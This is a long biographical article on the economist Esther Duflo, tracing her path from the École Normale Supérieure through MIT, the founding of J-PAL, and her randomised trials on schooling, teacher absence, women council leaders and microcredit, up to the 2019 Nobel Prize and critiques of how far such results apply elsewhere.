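# Esther Duflo: her career from the École Normale Supérieure to the Nobel Prize and Zurich

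## How did a history student become a development economist?

Esther Duflo is a French-American economist who works in development economics, the study of why people and countries are poor and what raises their living standards. She did much to make the randomised trial, a test in which chance decides who gets a programme, a standard tool of the field. In 2019 she shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer. In an interview reported in *Life's work* (Daniel, 2025), she said she has spent her career finding out "which policies are effective, which are not", and so which ones should be expanded.

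### Paris and Moscow

In 1992 Duflo entered the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, one of the grandes écoles, which select students by competitive examination. Candidates usually prepare by staying at a lycée for two years after finishing secondary school. In *Esther Duflo*, her autobiographical essay for the Nobel Foundation, she recalls choosing the social-science track because it let her continue mathematics, philosophy and history together, though it also required sociology and economics. She meant to study history, and economics became her second subject more or less by accident. On admissions day that June, Daniel Cohen, the professor in charge of economics, was looking for recruits and persuaded her that the discipline was perfect for a jack-of-all-trades.

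Since childhood, Duflo had felt that she owed the world something for her luck in being born into a comfortable, educated family. She had tried to repay it by helping in soup kitchens and volunteering for a year in a prison, but felt she was "hardly making a dent". She came to see history as too remote from anyone's life to be useful, and she found economics "just dreadfully boring".

So in 1993 she left for Moscow, where the school had offered her a year as a French teaching assistant at a new social-science university. She wrote her history dissertation there. Although she had been a rather undisciplined student, Cohen hired her for one of his projects and found her a job with the American economist Jeffrey Sachs's team, which was advising the Russian Ministry of Finance. By her own account she knew no economics, but she spoke Russian well and was willing to try things. One early task was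 to find a directory of factories and draw a stratified random sample by sorting them into groups and picking some at random from each. She made up a procedure and did most of it by hand.

The economy was collapsing around Duflo. People were going hungry while others built empires by buying up shares in national industries, and several rival teams of foreign and local economists were telling the government what to do. She did not think any of them was necessarily right, but she was struck by how much influence they had, "especially perhaps given how little they knew", and decided that she wanted their job. She was recalling this a quarter of a century later, and her story may be neater than the events were. By her account, she went into economics because economists were powerful, before she had much reason to believe that they were good at it.

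Duflo met Thomas Piketty, the French economist later known for his work on inequality, in Russia while he was teaching at MIT. He told her that MIT would teach her the economics she needed to be useful. According to her curriculum vitae (Duflo, 2026), she took her degrees in history and economics from the École Normale in 1994 and a master's in economics in 1995 from DELTA, a joint centre of three Paris schools that later became the Paris School of Economics. Her application to MIT nearly failed. Nobody there had heard of her multidisciplinary programme, and the admissions officer, who she later learned was Abhijit Banerjee, put her file on the reject pile. Piketty persuaded a colleague to take a chance on her.

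### What MIT taught her

One of Duflo's first classes in the autumn of 1995 was development economics, which Banerjee and Kremer taught together to a very small group from MIT and Harvard. She lists six students, including herself, all of whom became development economists. She says a single lecture hooked her, because the two men were still searching, in front of the class, for what made their field different.

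Banerjee was building a theory of development around the poverty trap, the idea that being poor changes a person's opportunities in ways that sometimes keep them poor. Duflo connected this with something she had suspected since primary school, when a friend she thought much cleverer than herself struggled and had to repeat a year. She suspected that many people never get the chance to discover what they are good at. The theory also offered some hope, since the right push might free people from the trap.

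Kremer, meanwhile, was running a randomised trial in Kenya, giving free textbooks to schools chosen at random. Because the choice has nothing to do with how good a school is or how rich its parents are, the schools with and without the books should be alike on average at the start, so a researcher can attribute later differences to the books. Outside an experiment, as Duflo told Clement in *Interview with Esther Duflo (2011)*, "when things differ, there are reasons for it", and those reasons get mixed up with the effect of the policy.

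The class watched the textbook trials unfold. Kremer started with seven schools and got a result he had not expected. He then tried a larger sample and new tests, but the results were still unexpected. Free textbooks did little for the average pupil's learning. Duflo concluded that such research was hard, but worth doing because the results were so often surprising. Most of Kremer's colleagues thought he was a little crazy and waited for him to go back to macroeconomics. Banerjee saw the trials as a way to test any theory in the field, and soon began running his own.

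Banerjee and Joshua Angrist became her two thesis advisers. Angrist was a leading figure in what economists call the credibility revolution, a turn towards studies designed to make clear why a comparison should reveal cause and effect. He taught her to approach any data by asking what the ideal experiment would be, and then how the actual situation differed from it.

Researchers often can't run the ideal experiment, so they have to look for a natural experiment, which is a policy or event they didn't design that affects some people and not others in a way that allows a fair comparison. The survey *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) describes two well-known cases, Angrist's own study of how military conscription affected men's later civilian lives and David Card's study of the Florida labour market after an unexpected wave of Cuban immigrants arrived in 1980. Duflo found a natural experiment in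 Indonesia.

### The Indonesian schools

In 1973 the Indonesian government, rich with oil revenue, began to build primary schools at a pace the World Bank thought no country had matched. Duflo studied the programme in her thesis research, which led to her *American Economic Review* article *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia* (Duflo, 2001). She counts 61,807 new schools by 1978–79, about two for every 1,000 children. Enrolment among children aged 7 to 12 rose from 69 percent to 83 percent over roughly the same years. She wanted to know whether the new schools kept people in education longer, and whether the extra education raised their wages.

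Children who stay in school longer tend to come from better-off families and places and might have earned more anyway, so comparing the wages of adults with more and less schooling does not show how much schooling raises wages. Comparing districts is even more misleading. The government deliberately built more schools where more children were out of school, so the districts with the most new schools also had the least educated people, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that building schools reduces education.

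Duflo got round this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change between age groups in places much affected by a policy with the same change in places less affected. Indonesian children normally attend primary school from 7 to 12. Anyone aged 12 or over in 1974, when the first of the new schools opened, was too old to benefit, while a child of 2 to 6 could spend all of primary school under the programme. Duflo took a 1995 survey covering 152,989 men born between 1950 and 1972 and matched each man to the number of schools planned for his birth district. She used birthplace because parents might have moved to be near a school, whereas all these men were born before the building began.

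The article sets out the idea in a small table of averages for the men who worked for a wage:

| Average years of education | Regions with many new schools | Regions with fewer new schools |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 2 to 6 in 1974 | 8.49 | 9.76 |
| Aged 12 to 17 in 1974 | 8.02 | 9.40 |
| Gain of the younger group | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Education was rising everywhere, and the regions on the right show roughly how much it would have risen on the left anyway. Subtracting their gain of 0.36 years from the gain of 0.47 on the left leaves 0.12 years (the article works from unrounded figures). The regions on the left received 0.90 more schools per 1,000 children, so the effect is about 0.13 years of education for each additional school per 1,000 children.

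All of this assumes that without the programme, education would have risen equally fast in both kinds of region. Duflo tested this by running the same comparison on two groups who were both too old to benefit, men aged 12 to 17 and 18 to 24 in 1974. The result was 0.034 years, close to the zero expected if the assumption holds. But the table is too coarse to prove much. The 0.12 has a standard error, a measure of how much such a figure tends to vary by chance, of 0.089, so the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the 0.034.

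She therefore moved to a regression, which uses every district's actual number of schools instead of two broad groups:

*years of education = district effect + birth-year effect + γ × (schools per 1,000 children × young enough to benefit) + other controls + error*

The district effect accounts for permanent differences between places, and the birth-year effect accounts for changes across the whole country. The remaining term, γ, is the extra schooling associated with one more school per 1,000 children. Her estimates of it were statistically significant and ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 years, with the higher ones coming when she allowed for earlier enrolment and for a water and sanitation programme running at the same time. When she estimated the effect separately for each year of age, it was close to zero for those too old to benefit and grew among younger boys. It showed up mainly in the completion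 of primary school, the level the government was building for. The effect was large in thinly populated regions and absent in crowded ones, which suggests that a shorter walk to school mattered most.

Wages rose too, by 1.5 to 2.7 percent for each school per 1,000 children. If the schools affected wages only by adding years of education, then dividing the effect on wages by the effect on education gives the value of one more year. The raw table gives around 22 percent, which is too noisy to use, but the full regressions give 6.8 to 10.6 percent. The simple correlation between education and wages in the same data gives a similar figure, about 7.8 percent. Duflo read this similarity as evidence against economists who believed that family background badly inflated the usual estimates for poor countries.

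The study has weak points, several of which Duflo raised herself. Fewer than half the men worked for a wage, and education made wage work more likely, so the sample of wage earners was skewed. When she filled in likely incomes for the self-employed, one version of the estimate fell to 3.5 percent. The government was also promoting education in other ways and abolished primary school fees in 1978, so building the same schools in another country might achieve less. The study's method, difference-in-differences, can also make results look more certain than they are. In 2004 Duflo, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that the usual calculations do this when outcomes change slowly from year to year and policies seldom change. In *Esther Duflo*, Udry (2011) calls the Indonesia study "exceptionally clean" and notes that the 2004 paper had become her most cited.

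David Roodman later reanalysed the study for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *Does putting kids in school now put money in their pockets later*, he "wound up skeptical that the paper made its case". The October 2025 version of his technical comment, Roodman (2022), *Schooling and Labor Market Consequences of School Construction in Indonesia*, is somewhat less critical. After he corrected errors in the data and adjusted for possible biases, the headline estimates generally did not hold up, and he could no longer estimate the return to a year of school precisely. Yet the effects still tended to appear in the expected birth years and school grades, and he judges that the best explanation, "though weakened", is still that the new schools led to more education and the education to higher wages. The direction of Duflo's result is therefore better supported than the range of 7 to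 10 percent. Akresh, Halim and Kleemans (2018), in *Long-term and Intergenerational Effects of Education*, further support the effect on education. Using survey data from 2016, they found more schooling among both the men and the women whom the programme reached.

Duflo also estimated that the school programme earned a return of 8.8 to 12 percent a year, well above what the government paid to borrow, though its yearly benefits overtook its yearly costs only in 1996 or 1997. Much of the benefit came from Indonesia's rapid growth. If the economy had grown by 2 percent a year from 1973 onwards, all but one of her calculations would have shown a small loss.

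Those sums assumed that having more educated young workers would not change the value of education in the labour market or anyone else's wages. In *The Medium Run Effects of Educational Expansion*, Duflo (2002) found that the wages of men too old for the new schools had risen more slowly in districts where the government built many schools. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of primary school graduates in the workforce left these men's wages 3.8 to 10 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. She argues that investment in machinery and buildings had not kept pace, even 25 years after the programme began, so more skilled workers were sharing much the same equipment. The first article's estimate of the return to a year of school covers a man's gain from his own education but does not include these losses to older men.

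Duflo received her doctorate in 1999 for her thesis, *Three Essays in Empirical Development Economics*, and MIT hired her straight away. Her research in Indonesia had relied on the government happening to build schools in a pattern she could study. Duflo writes that she used her first pay cheque and a little research money to set up her first "real" experiment.

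## How was J-PAL founded, and how does it work?

MIT's economics department seldom hired its own graduates, but in 1999 it needed to replace Kremer, who had unexpectedly decided to move to Harvard. Duflo recalls that the department felt Banerjee needed a colleague to keep building up development economics. Christopher Udry tried to recruit her to Yale but ended up agreeing with her that MIT was perhaps uniquely suited to the work she planned.

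In her curriculum vitae, Duflo (2026) lists a year's leave at Princeton in 2001–02 and promotions to associate professor in 2002 and full professor in 2004, five years after her doctorate. Some accounts date the full professorship to 2003. In 2005 she became the Abdul Latif Jameel Professor of Poverty Alleviation and Development Economics. The chair shares its name with the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, or J-PAL, the research network she had helped found in 2003.

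### The founding

In 2003 Duflo, Banerjee and Sendhil Mullainathan were considering jobs elsewhere, and MIT decided, as Duflo puts it, "to do something to humor us". The three proposed a centre that would run randomised trials and take the results to policy makers. Bengt Holmström, who chaired the department, saw the value of the idea more clearly than they did, she says, and secured money for it from MIT.

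The founders thought there was far too much work for three people, so they planned a network to support anyone ready to use randomised trials to improve policies for the poor. The timeline on J-PAL's *About Us* page lists Marianne Bertrand, Dean Karlan, Michael Kremer, Dan Levy and Edward Miguel as the first affiliated professors, who are university researchers in the network but employed elsewhere. These five and the founders are presumably the eight affiliates Duflo remembers.

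Rachel Glennerster, Kremer's wife and an economist who had worked at the British Treasury and the International Monetary Fund, became executive director in 2004. Duflo credits her with the lab's name and its mission of reducing poverty by getting scientific evidence into policy. Glennerster started with three other staff and two barely heated offices, and ran the lab until 2017.

MIT's initial funding would not have supported much work. Susan Hockfield, who became the university's president soon afterwards, made the lab a fundraising priority, which brought it to the attention of Mohammed Jameel, a businessman and MIT alumnus. In 2005 he gave it three endowments, and the lab took the name of his late father. He also challenged the founders to improve the lives of 100 million people through better policies within ten years. Duflo thought this sounded like a lot, but they agreed.

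An endowment gave the lab an income that did not depend on winning a grant for each project. To meet its target, the lab now needed governments and charities to act on its findings, whereas academics can usually regard a study as finished once a journal has published it. The lab set up a training group in 2005, opened its first regional office in 2007 and created a separate policy group in 2009.

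### From a question to a published result

J-PAL does not employ its affiliated professors. They choose their own topics and raise their own funds, according to J-PAL's *Affiliated Professors* page. The lab's staff introduce them to governments and charities, help them design surveys and collect data, and run funds that researchers compete for. Duflo's research with Pratham, an Indian education charity, is a clear example of how an evaluation works. The research began in 2001, before the lab existed.

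It started with a problem both sides wanted to solve: most Indian children were in school, but many were learning very little. In *Remedying Education* (Banerjee, Cole and colleagues, 2007), Duflo and her three co-authors report that only 19.5 percent of third-grade pupils in the city of Vadodara could correctly answer questions on first-grade maths. In other trials, flip charts and extra teachers had done no more for the average pupil than Kremer's textbooks. But the textbooks had helped the children who were already doing well, perhaps because the books were in English, the third language of most pupils. That suggested lessons were too hard for everyone else, and that extra help might work if it went to the children who had fallen behind.

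Pratham already ran such a programme. It hired a *balsakhi* ("child's friend"), a young woman from the neighbourhood who had finished secondary school, and trained her for two weeks. She took 15 to 20 struggling children out of class for two hours of the four-hour school day and taught them the reading and arithmetic they should have learned in the first two grades. Pratham paid her 500 to 750 rupees a month, at most a tenth of a new teacher's salary.

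In 2001–02 the researchers randomly divided 98 government primary schools in Vadodara into two halves. One half got a balsakhi for grade 3 and the other got one for grade 4. Every school received some help, which makes it easier for a charity to agree to a lottery, and the third-graders in one half could be compared with the third-graders in the other. The following year the halves swapped grades and 24 more schools joined. This design would understate the programme's effect if head teachers moved resources to the grade without a balsakhi, but the researchers found that schools had almost nothing to move. To see whether the results held elsewhere, they ran a similar trial in 77 schools in one ward of Mumbai.

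They tested the children at the start and end of each school year, going back several times for absent pupils and then looking for them at home. They estimated the effect with a regression:

*score at end of year − score at start = α + β × (school had a balsakhi for that grade) + γ × (score at start) + error*

Here β is the effect of the programme. With random assignment, the term for the starting score mainly makes the estimate more precise.

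Communal riots in 2002 disrupted Vadodara's schools, and about 17 percent of the children there missed the final test that year, in similar proportions in both groups. In Mumbai, a third of the schools due to get a balsakhi in the second year never got one. Leaving those schools out could have biased the comparison, since the schools that did get a balsakhi may have been better run. The researchers therefore kept them in their randomly assigned group, then adjusted the estimate upwards to account for the missing balsakhis.

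The programme raised average scores across both cities by 0.14 standard deviations in its first year and 0.28 in its second. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, which lets researchers compare effects across different tests. Most of the gain went to children whom the balsakhi taught. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that these children improved by about 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of what a child in the comparison group learned in a year. They found no clear benefit for classmates who remained in the smaller class, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

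Pratham also ran a programme in Vadodara in which fourth-graders shared a computer for two hours a week and played maths games that matched their level. Maths scores rose by 0.35 standard deviations in the first year and 0.47 in the second, with no effect on language. The programme cost about $15 per pupil a year, against $2.25 for the balsakhi programme. Udry puts the gains from the two programmes at 0.15 to 0.35 standard deviations while they ran, which fits most of the estimates but leaves out the largest.

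The researchers then did something that was unusual at the time and tested the children again a year after the programmes had ended. These are the effects of the balsakhi programme in Vadodara on maths and language combined, in standard deviations:

| Children by starting score | End of the 2002–03 school year | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Middle third | 0.34 | 0.00 |
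| Strongest third | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All children | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Only the figure for the weakest third is still statistically distinguishable from zero in the last column. The effect of the computer games on maths had also shrunk, to about 0.09. Some of the original gain may have come from knowledge that the children soon forgot, or from pupils trying harder on the test because they were grateful for the help. Children may also need continued teaching to keep their gains. In Mumbai, two years of the programme had a larger effect than one. The trials showed that low-cost teaching at the right level could work quickly, but the evidence for a lasting effect was much weaker.

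The article came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in August 2007, six years after the first trial began. J-PAL has also published more than 1,200 short summaries of its researchers' studies for officials who don't read the journals.

### The long road to Teaching at the Right Level

Pratham's method, now known as Teaching at the Right Level, groups children for part of the day or year by what they can already do, regardless of age. Getting the method into ordinary government schools took another decade of trials, which the American Economic Association's *From RCT to Policy* (2017) describes.

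Pratham first took the method to villages in northern India, where it replaced paid tutors with trained volunteers to save money. Children who came to the classes learned, but many of those who needed help most never came, and volunteers kept dropping out. The obvious answer was to work through the schools, where the children already were. But critics of randomised trials had warned that a result from a small project run by a charity may not hold when a government runs the programme on a large scale. Duflo and her colleagues take up this concern in *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies*.

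The critics had a point. *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* reports tests of several ways of bringing the method into government schools in four states, starting with Bihar and Uttarakhand. Giving teachers Pratham's materials had no effect on learning, and neither did training them to use the materials. Volunteers helped when they held classes outside school hours, but during the school day teachers drew them into teaching the ordinary curriculum.

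Yet the same government teachers used the method successfully in one-month summer camps, so they were evidently capable of it. But during the school year, parents and school authorities expected them to finish the curriculum, which left no time for going back to basics. Pratham and the researchers therefore tried setting time aside for the method. One version added an hour to the school day, and another brought Pratham's volunteers into schools to run "learning camps". Both worked well enough to expand. By 2017, 107,921 schools in 13 Indian states, with nearly five million pupils, had the extra hour, and the camps had reached about 200,000 more pupils.

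"You have to be patient, and you also have to be persistent," Duflo told the association. The early trials would not have been enough to show a government what to do. The first attempts to copy the method in regular classrooms failed, and it took further trials to find out that the method needed protected time.

### How the network grew

J-PAL spread by setting up regional offices, nearly all of them inside universities or research institutes. J-PAL gives these dates:

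| Year | Office | Host | Affiliated professors worldwide that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | South Asia | Institute for Financial Management and Research, Chennai | 15 |
| 2008 | Europe | Paris School of Economics | 27 |
| 2009 | Latin America and the Caribbean | Pontificia Universidad Católica, Santiago | 43 |
| 2010 | Africa | University of Cape Town | 51 |
| 2013 | Southeast Asia | University of Indonesia | 90 |
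| 2013 | North America | MIT | 90 |
| 2020 | Middle East and North Africa | American University in Cairo | 224 |

The offices find partners, supervise fieldwork and advise governments in their regions. J-PAL employs more than 400 staff. Iqbal Dhaliwal, who had set up the policy group, has been its global executive director since 2018. Innovations for Poverty Action, a charity that Karlan founded, has worked closely with J-PAL from the beginning and runs offices in 16 countries.

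In 2013 the network also began to admit "invited researchers", who typically have less experience of running trials. J-PAL's *By the Numbers* now lists more than 390 affiliated professors and 765 invited researchers, who have together carried out over 2,500 evaluations in 124 countries. That count probably includes work that researchers did before they joined, because J-PAL's chart starts at 103 evaluations in 2003, far more than a new lab with eight affiliates could have produced. The invited researchers are less widely spread than the trials, with 61 percent at American universities in 2025. J-PAL's funding, mentoring and training programmes for researchers based in poorer countries have had 128 scholars and fellows so far.

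Training has grown even faster. J-PAL held its first short courses in 2005, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Chennai, and has since taught more than 32,000 people how to run a randomised trial. Its online courses with MIT, which started in 2017 and also cover economics and statistics, have attracted 369,000 learners, over two thirds of them from low- and middle-income countries. Far fewer people finish than enrol, however. When J-PAL put its introductory course online in 2014, more than 12,000 people signed up and nearly 1,000 earned a certificate. People who do well in the online programme with MIT can apply to a master's course there, whose first class of 22 students, from 14 countries, graduated in 2020.

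### What "850 million people reached" means

Jameel's target gave J-PAL a reason to count the people it had reached, and J-PAL now puts the total at more than 850 million. When the total was 400 million, J-PAL's *Moving from evidence to policy change* explained that staff counted the people who took part in a programme after a randomised trial had shown it was effective and led to a decision to expand it.

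J-PAL now uses a looser description, referring to people reached by programmes and policies that its researchers' evaluations have "informed". The total has risen quickly. Mark Sullivan, writing for MIT in 2023, gave it as more than half a billion. J-PAL's *Policy and Scale Engagement* put it above 600 million in a review of 2024, and the figure of 850 million appeared in the following year's material. Several large programmes expanded over this period, but some of the increase may come from counting more kinds of influence.

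Even an exact count of the people reached would not show how much good the programmes did, because it would leave out how much each person gained and how many would have received the programme without the research. A head count also gives everyone equal weight, although the programmes in J-PAL's examples provided very different things. School deworming programmes gave tablets to more than 280 million children in 2019, while some three million households have taken part in a much more intensive programme that gives the very poorest families months of support.

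If a state government had sent the materials from Pratham's failed versions to every school and trained every teacher, it would have reached millions of children, but the trials suggest that they would have learned no more than before. Counting the people reached can also miss useful results. The Indian state of Karnataka dropped a fingerprint system for monitoring doctors' attendance after a trial showed that it did not work, which saved taxpayers millions of dollars without bringing anyone into a programme.

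J-PAL says that Teaching at the Right Level has improved "learning opportunities" for more than 60 million students in India and Africa, but this figure again measures reach. Noam Angrist, Freitas and Rodriguez provide some evidence on learning. They studied the method in over 100,000 government schools in Uttar Pradesh and found a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, close to the 0.28 gain in the second year in Vadodara and Mumbai. They used difference-in-differences, not a randomised trial, but first checked that the technique gave similar answers to trials in India. Their result makes it more likely that the programme improves learning when a government runs it, at least in Uttar Pradesh.

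J-PAL wants to reach another 500 million people within ten years. With aid budgets shrinking, it plans to do this mostly through governments, which spend far more on health, education and social protection than all foreign donors combined. J-PAL's *From Pilot to Policy* acknowledges that large programmes often have to depart from the version researchers tested, because of cost, politics or how an administration works. Pratham's experience suggests that someone will have to keep measuring the results after those changes.

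## What did her prize-winning research find, and what do critics dispute?

Better lessons help only if teachers come to school. For a national survey, researchers made unannounced visits to Indian schools and found 24 percent of teachers absent during school hours. The figure was 44 percent in the village schools that the charity Seva Mandir ran in Rajasthan. Each of those schools had only one teacher, so it closed for the day when that teacher was absent.

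### Cameras in Rajasthan

Seva Mandir had tried scolding absent teachers and threatening to dismiss them. In September 2003 it tried cameras, in a randomised trial that Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010), in *Incentives Work*, describe. Teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools received a camera with a tamper-proof clock, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Monthly pay then followed a rule:

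*pay in rupees = 500 + 50 × (days worked beyond the first 10)*

Teachers in the camera schools could earn from 500 to 1,300 rupees, while those in 56 comparison schools kept their flat 1,000. The researchers sent someone unannounced to every school once a month to measure absence the same way in both groups. Over 30 months, the absence rate was 21 percent in the camera schools and 42 percent in the others.

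The visitors found that teachers who came to school taught as often as their colleagues in the comparison schools, even though some might have come only for the money. Children received about 30 percent more instruction. After a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, and much of the gain went to those who could already write. By February 2006, 26 percent of the pupils had moved on to government schools, compared with 16 percent in the comparison group.

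The trial introduced the cameras and the new pay together, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues used the pay rule to do so. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer reach the eleventh day, when the bonus began, and had nothing to gain by coming in until the next month. Teachers in that position worked significantly more once the new month started. The researchers also used the daily records to model how teachers decided each day whether to work, then set the bonus to zero. The model's predicted attendance was close to actual attendance in the comparison schools, which suggests that money explains most of the effect.

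A later test of the model was less impressive than "Incentives Work" suggests. In December 2006 Seva Mandir raised teachers' minimum pay to 700 rupees for up to 12 days' work, with 70 for each further day. The preferred versions of the model predicted that teachers would work between 17.8 and 20.2 days a month. They worked 17.39, barely more than the 17.16 they had worked before.

These teachers were on short contracts and had little political power. When Rajasthan's government set up a similar scheme for its nurses, absence fell by about half in the first few months, while the government carried out its threat to cut pay. Officials then began to grant exemptions. Monitoring continued, but the nurses were soon absent as often as those outside the scheme.

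### Women at the head of village councils

Duflo's study of women leaders used randomisation that Indian officials had already done. A constitutional amendment required states to reserve a third of village council headships for women. Officials listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved every third headship for a woman. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Chattopadhyay and Duflo rebuilt the list for Birbhum, a district of West Bengal, and confirmed that officials had followed the rule.

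Each council looks after wells, roads and other local works for around 10,000 people. The researchers surveyed villages under 161 councils in Birbhum and 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a much poorer district of Rajasthan. They worked with groups of villagers to map each place and mark what the council had built or repaired in the previous two years.

To find out what women wanted, they also counted the requests and complaints that villagers had taken to the council, because people tend to give respectable answers in opinion surveys. Women raised drinking water more often than men in both districts. In Birbhum, where women did much of the paid work on roads, roads made up 31 percent of women's requests for public works and 25 percent of men's. In Udaipur, where men often left the village to look for work, roads made up 13 percent of women's requests and 23 percent of men's.

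| What the researchers found | Headship reserved for a woman | Headship not reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Birbhum: water facilities built or repaired, per village | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| Birbhum: villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% |
| Birbhum: councils with an informal education centre | 67% | 82% |
| Udaipur: water facilities built or repaired, per hamlet | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Udaipur: hamlets with roads in good condition | 90% | 98% |

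The reversal on roads is the most persuasive part of the study. Under women leaders, roads were better in the district where women wanted them more than men did, and worse in the district where women wanted them less. If women leaders were simply more honest or hard-working, roads should have been better in both. Irrigation doesn't fit this pattern, because men in Birbhum asked for it far more often than women did, yet the researchers found no significant difference in spending on it.

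Many people suspected that the women were fronts for their husbands. Chattopadhyay and Duflo found some support for this. Among women in reserved posts, 43 percent said their husbands helped them, while 13 percent of heads elsewhere had help from a spouse. The women also had almost three years less schooling than the other heads, and none had led a council before. Allowing for these differences did not change the result. The women's priorities resembled those of other women, and they did not respond more than other leaders to complaints from their own villages.

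The study shows that a leader's sex changed what councils built, at least in these two districts. It can't show that villages were better off overall, and in Birbhum the extra wells came with fewer education centres.

### Microcredit in Hyderabad

By 2005 many people believed that microcredit, small loans to poor people without collateral, could lift families out of poverty by letting them start businesses. Lenders had plenty of stories about successful clients, but nobody had tested the usual group loans in a randomised trial.

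*The Miracle of Microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with Spandana, a fast-growing Indian lender that agreed to open branches in 52 of 104 poor neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, chosen at random. Spandana lent to groups of six to ten women who were jointly responsible for repayment. A first loan was 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time, repaid over 50 weeks at 24 percent annual interest. Borrowers could spend the money as they liked.

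Surveyors interviewed about 6,850 households 15 to 18 months after lending began. In the neighbourhoods with a Spandana branch, 26.7 percent of households had a loan from a microfinance lender, though Spandana had expected 80 percent. Rival lenders had meanwhile moved into the comparison areas, where 18.3 percent had one.

Households in the Spandana areas were no more likely to run a business. Those with businesses invested more. Average profits rose among businesses that had existed before the lender came, but the increase came entirely from a few very profitable ones. Families bought more durable goods and spent less on what they called temptations. Their total consumption did not measurably change, and neither did health, education or women's power within the household. Two years later, when microcredit was available almost everywhere, businesses in the original Spandana areas had more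 assets, but average consumption still did not differ.

The lack of a measurable change does not show that the loans had no effect. Only 8.4 more households in every hundred had borrowed. If the loans affected nobody else, a gain of 1,200 rupees for each extra borrower would have raised the neighbourhood average by only about 100 rupees, which is hard to detect. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the local economy was booming and that Spandana had kept the neighbourhoods it cared most about out of the lottery.

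Spandana took the first results calmly and encouraged the follow-up survey, but others objected. In April 2010 six microfinance organisations, including ACCION International and the Grameen Foundation, published *Measuring the Impact of Microfinance* (2010), arguing that researchers had asked narrow questions over too short a time. They offered accounts of individual clients, such as a woman in Lima who had built a three-storey house over 24 years of borrowing. The Financial Access Initiative replied in *An industry impact statement* that the six had produced no real measure of any benefit. Duflo was blunter, saying "We tried to help them" and concluding "Too bad", in remarks that the Center for Global Development's *New Yorker Profile of Esther Duflo* (2010) reproduces.

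Duflo was somewhat unfair to one opponent when she dismissed as "moronic" the argument that microcredit must help because poor people keep taking it up. The Center for Global Development points out that the note she was attacking included a warning against that inference, on the grounds that nobody would make it about heroin.

The lenders' argument about timing was stronger. *Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, including Duflo, 2019, revised 2024) examined Hyderabad again after six years. Among households that already had a business before microfinance arrived, those in the Spandana areas owned businesses with 35 percent more assets and twice the revenue. Credit had helped a minority of households a good deal, and the benefits grew over time.

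The wider evidence points the same way. Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, pooled seven randomised trials from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Her model separates two reasons why the studies might disagree:

*estimated effect in one study = true effect there + chance error*

*true effect there = average effect everywhere + local difference*

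Microcredit's average effects on business and consumption were around 5 percent of the level in the comparison groups, and may have been zero. The effect on profit was very close to zero for households with no previous business. For households that already had a business, it was large on average but varied more from place to place. An earlier review, co-written by Banerjee, had concluded that microcredit reduces spending on temptations and called this result robust, but Meager did not confirm it.

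### What the prizes rewarded

In 2009 Duflo received a MacArthur fellowship, a five-year grant that recipients may spend as they choose. The MacArthur Foundation (2009) credited her with bringing the rigour of drug trials to development policy, but it also singled out a study for which she ran no trial. She found that when South Africa greatly increased pensions for elderly black people, money paid to grandmothers improved the health of girls in the household, while money paid to grandfathers did not.

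Duflo won the John Bates Clark Medal in 2010. The American Economic Association gives it to an economist under 40 working in the United States, and many economists regard it as second only to the Nobel. The association's *Esther Duflo, Clark Medalist 2010* credits her with helping to set a new agenda for development economics through her research, her mentoring of young scholars and her part in running J-PAL. It covers the council study, the work on teachers and a study of Indian dams with Rohini Pande. Duflo and Pande found that dams helped districts downstream but harmed the districts where they were built, and on balance increased poverty. Oddly, the association reports only weak effects from the Indonesian schools, where Duflo's article had found significant ones.

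In 2019 Duflo, Banerjee and Kremer shared the Nobel Prize for "their experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". Duflo, then 46, was the youngest person to win the economics prize and the second woman, after Elinor Ostrom in 2009 (Grove, 2019, *French poverty scholar is second female Nobel economics laureate*).

Kremer's work came first, according to the committee, which credited him and his colleagues with showing how powerful field experiments could be in the schools of western Kenya in the mid-1990s. Kremer describes how this began in an interview reprinted in *Michael Kremer's Approach To Economics* (Ogden, 2026). A Kenyan friend had to pick seven schools for a charity's sponsorship programme, and Kremer suggested choosing 14 and selecting seven of them at random to receive it. He realised that economists could run trials without a huge government study, because charities were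 already funding some schools and not others.

According to the committee, Banerjee and Duflo, "often with Michael Kremer", then took the method to other questions and countries. The committee does not divide the credit between the two there. In its longer scientific background, it also stresses a chapter they wrote together in 2005 on why some firms and farms in poor countries are so much less productive than others nearby. Their careers still suggest a rough division. Banerjee, who is 11 years older, brought the theory of poverty traps that had drawn Duflo into the field. Duflo brought her training in cause and effect from Joshua Angrist, and pursued her own questions about women and public services with other co-authors. Udry also credits her with building much of the research apparatus that others now use.

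The committee cited remedial teaching that had reached more than five million Indian children as evidence of the research's practical benefit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also cited the heavy subsidies for preventive healthcare that many countries had introduced. Kremer's deworming research with Edward Miguel had shown why subsidies matter, since families largely stopped taking the pills when the charity charged even a small fee.

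### Does a result travel?

Duflo said in The New Yorker's *The Poverty Lab* (2010) that randomisation takes "the guesswork, the wizardry, the technical prowess" out of judging a policy. Angus Deaton, who won the economics Nobel in 2015, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think that applying the result somewhere else brings back the guesswork. This is the problem of external validity, or how far a result from one place and time holds in others.

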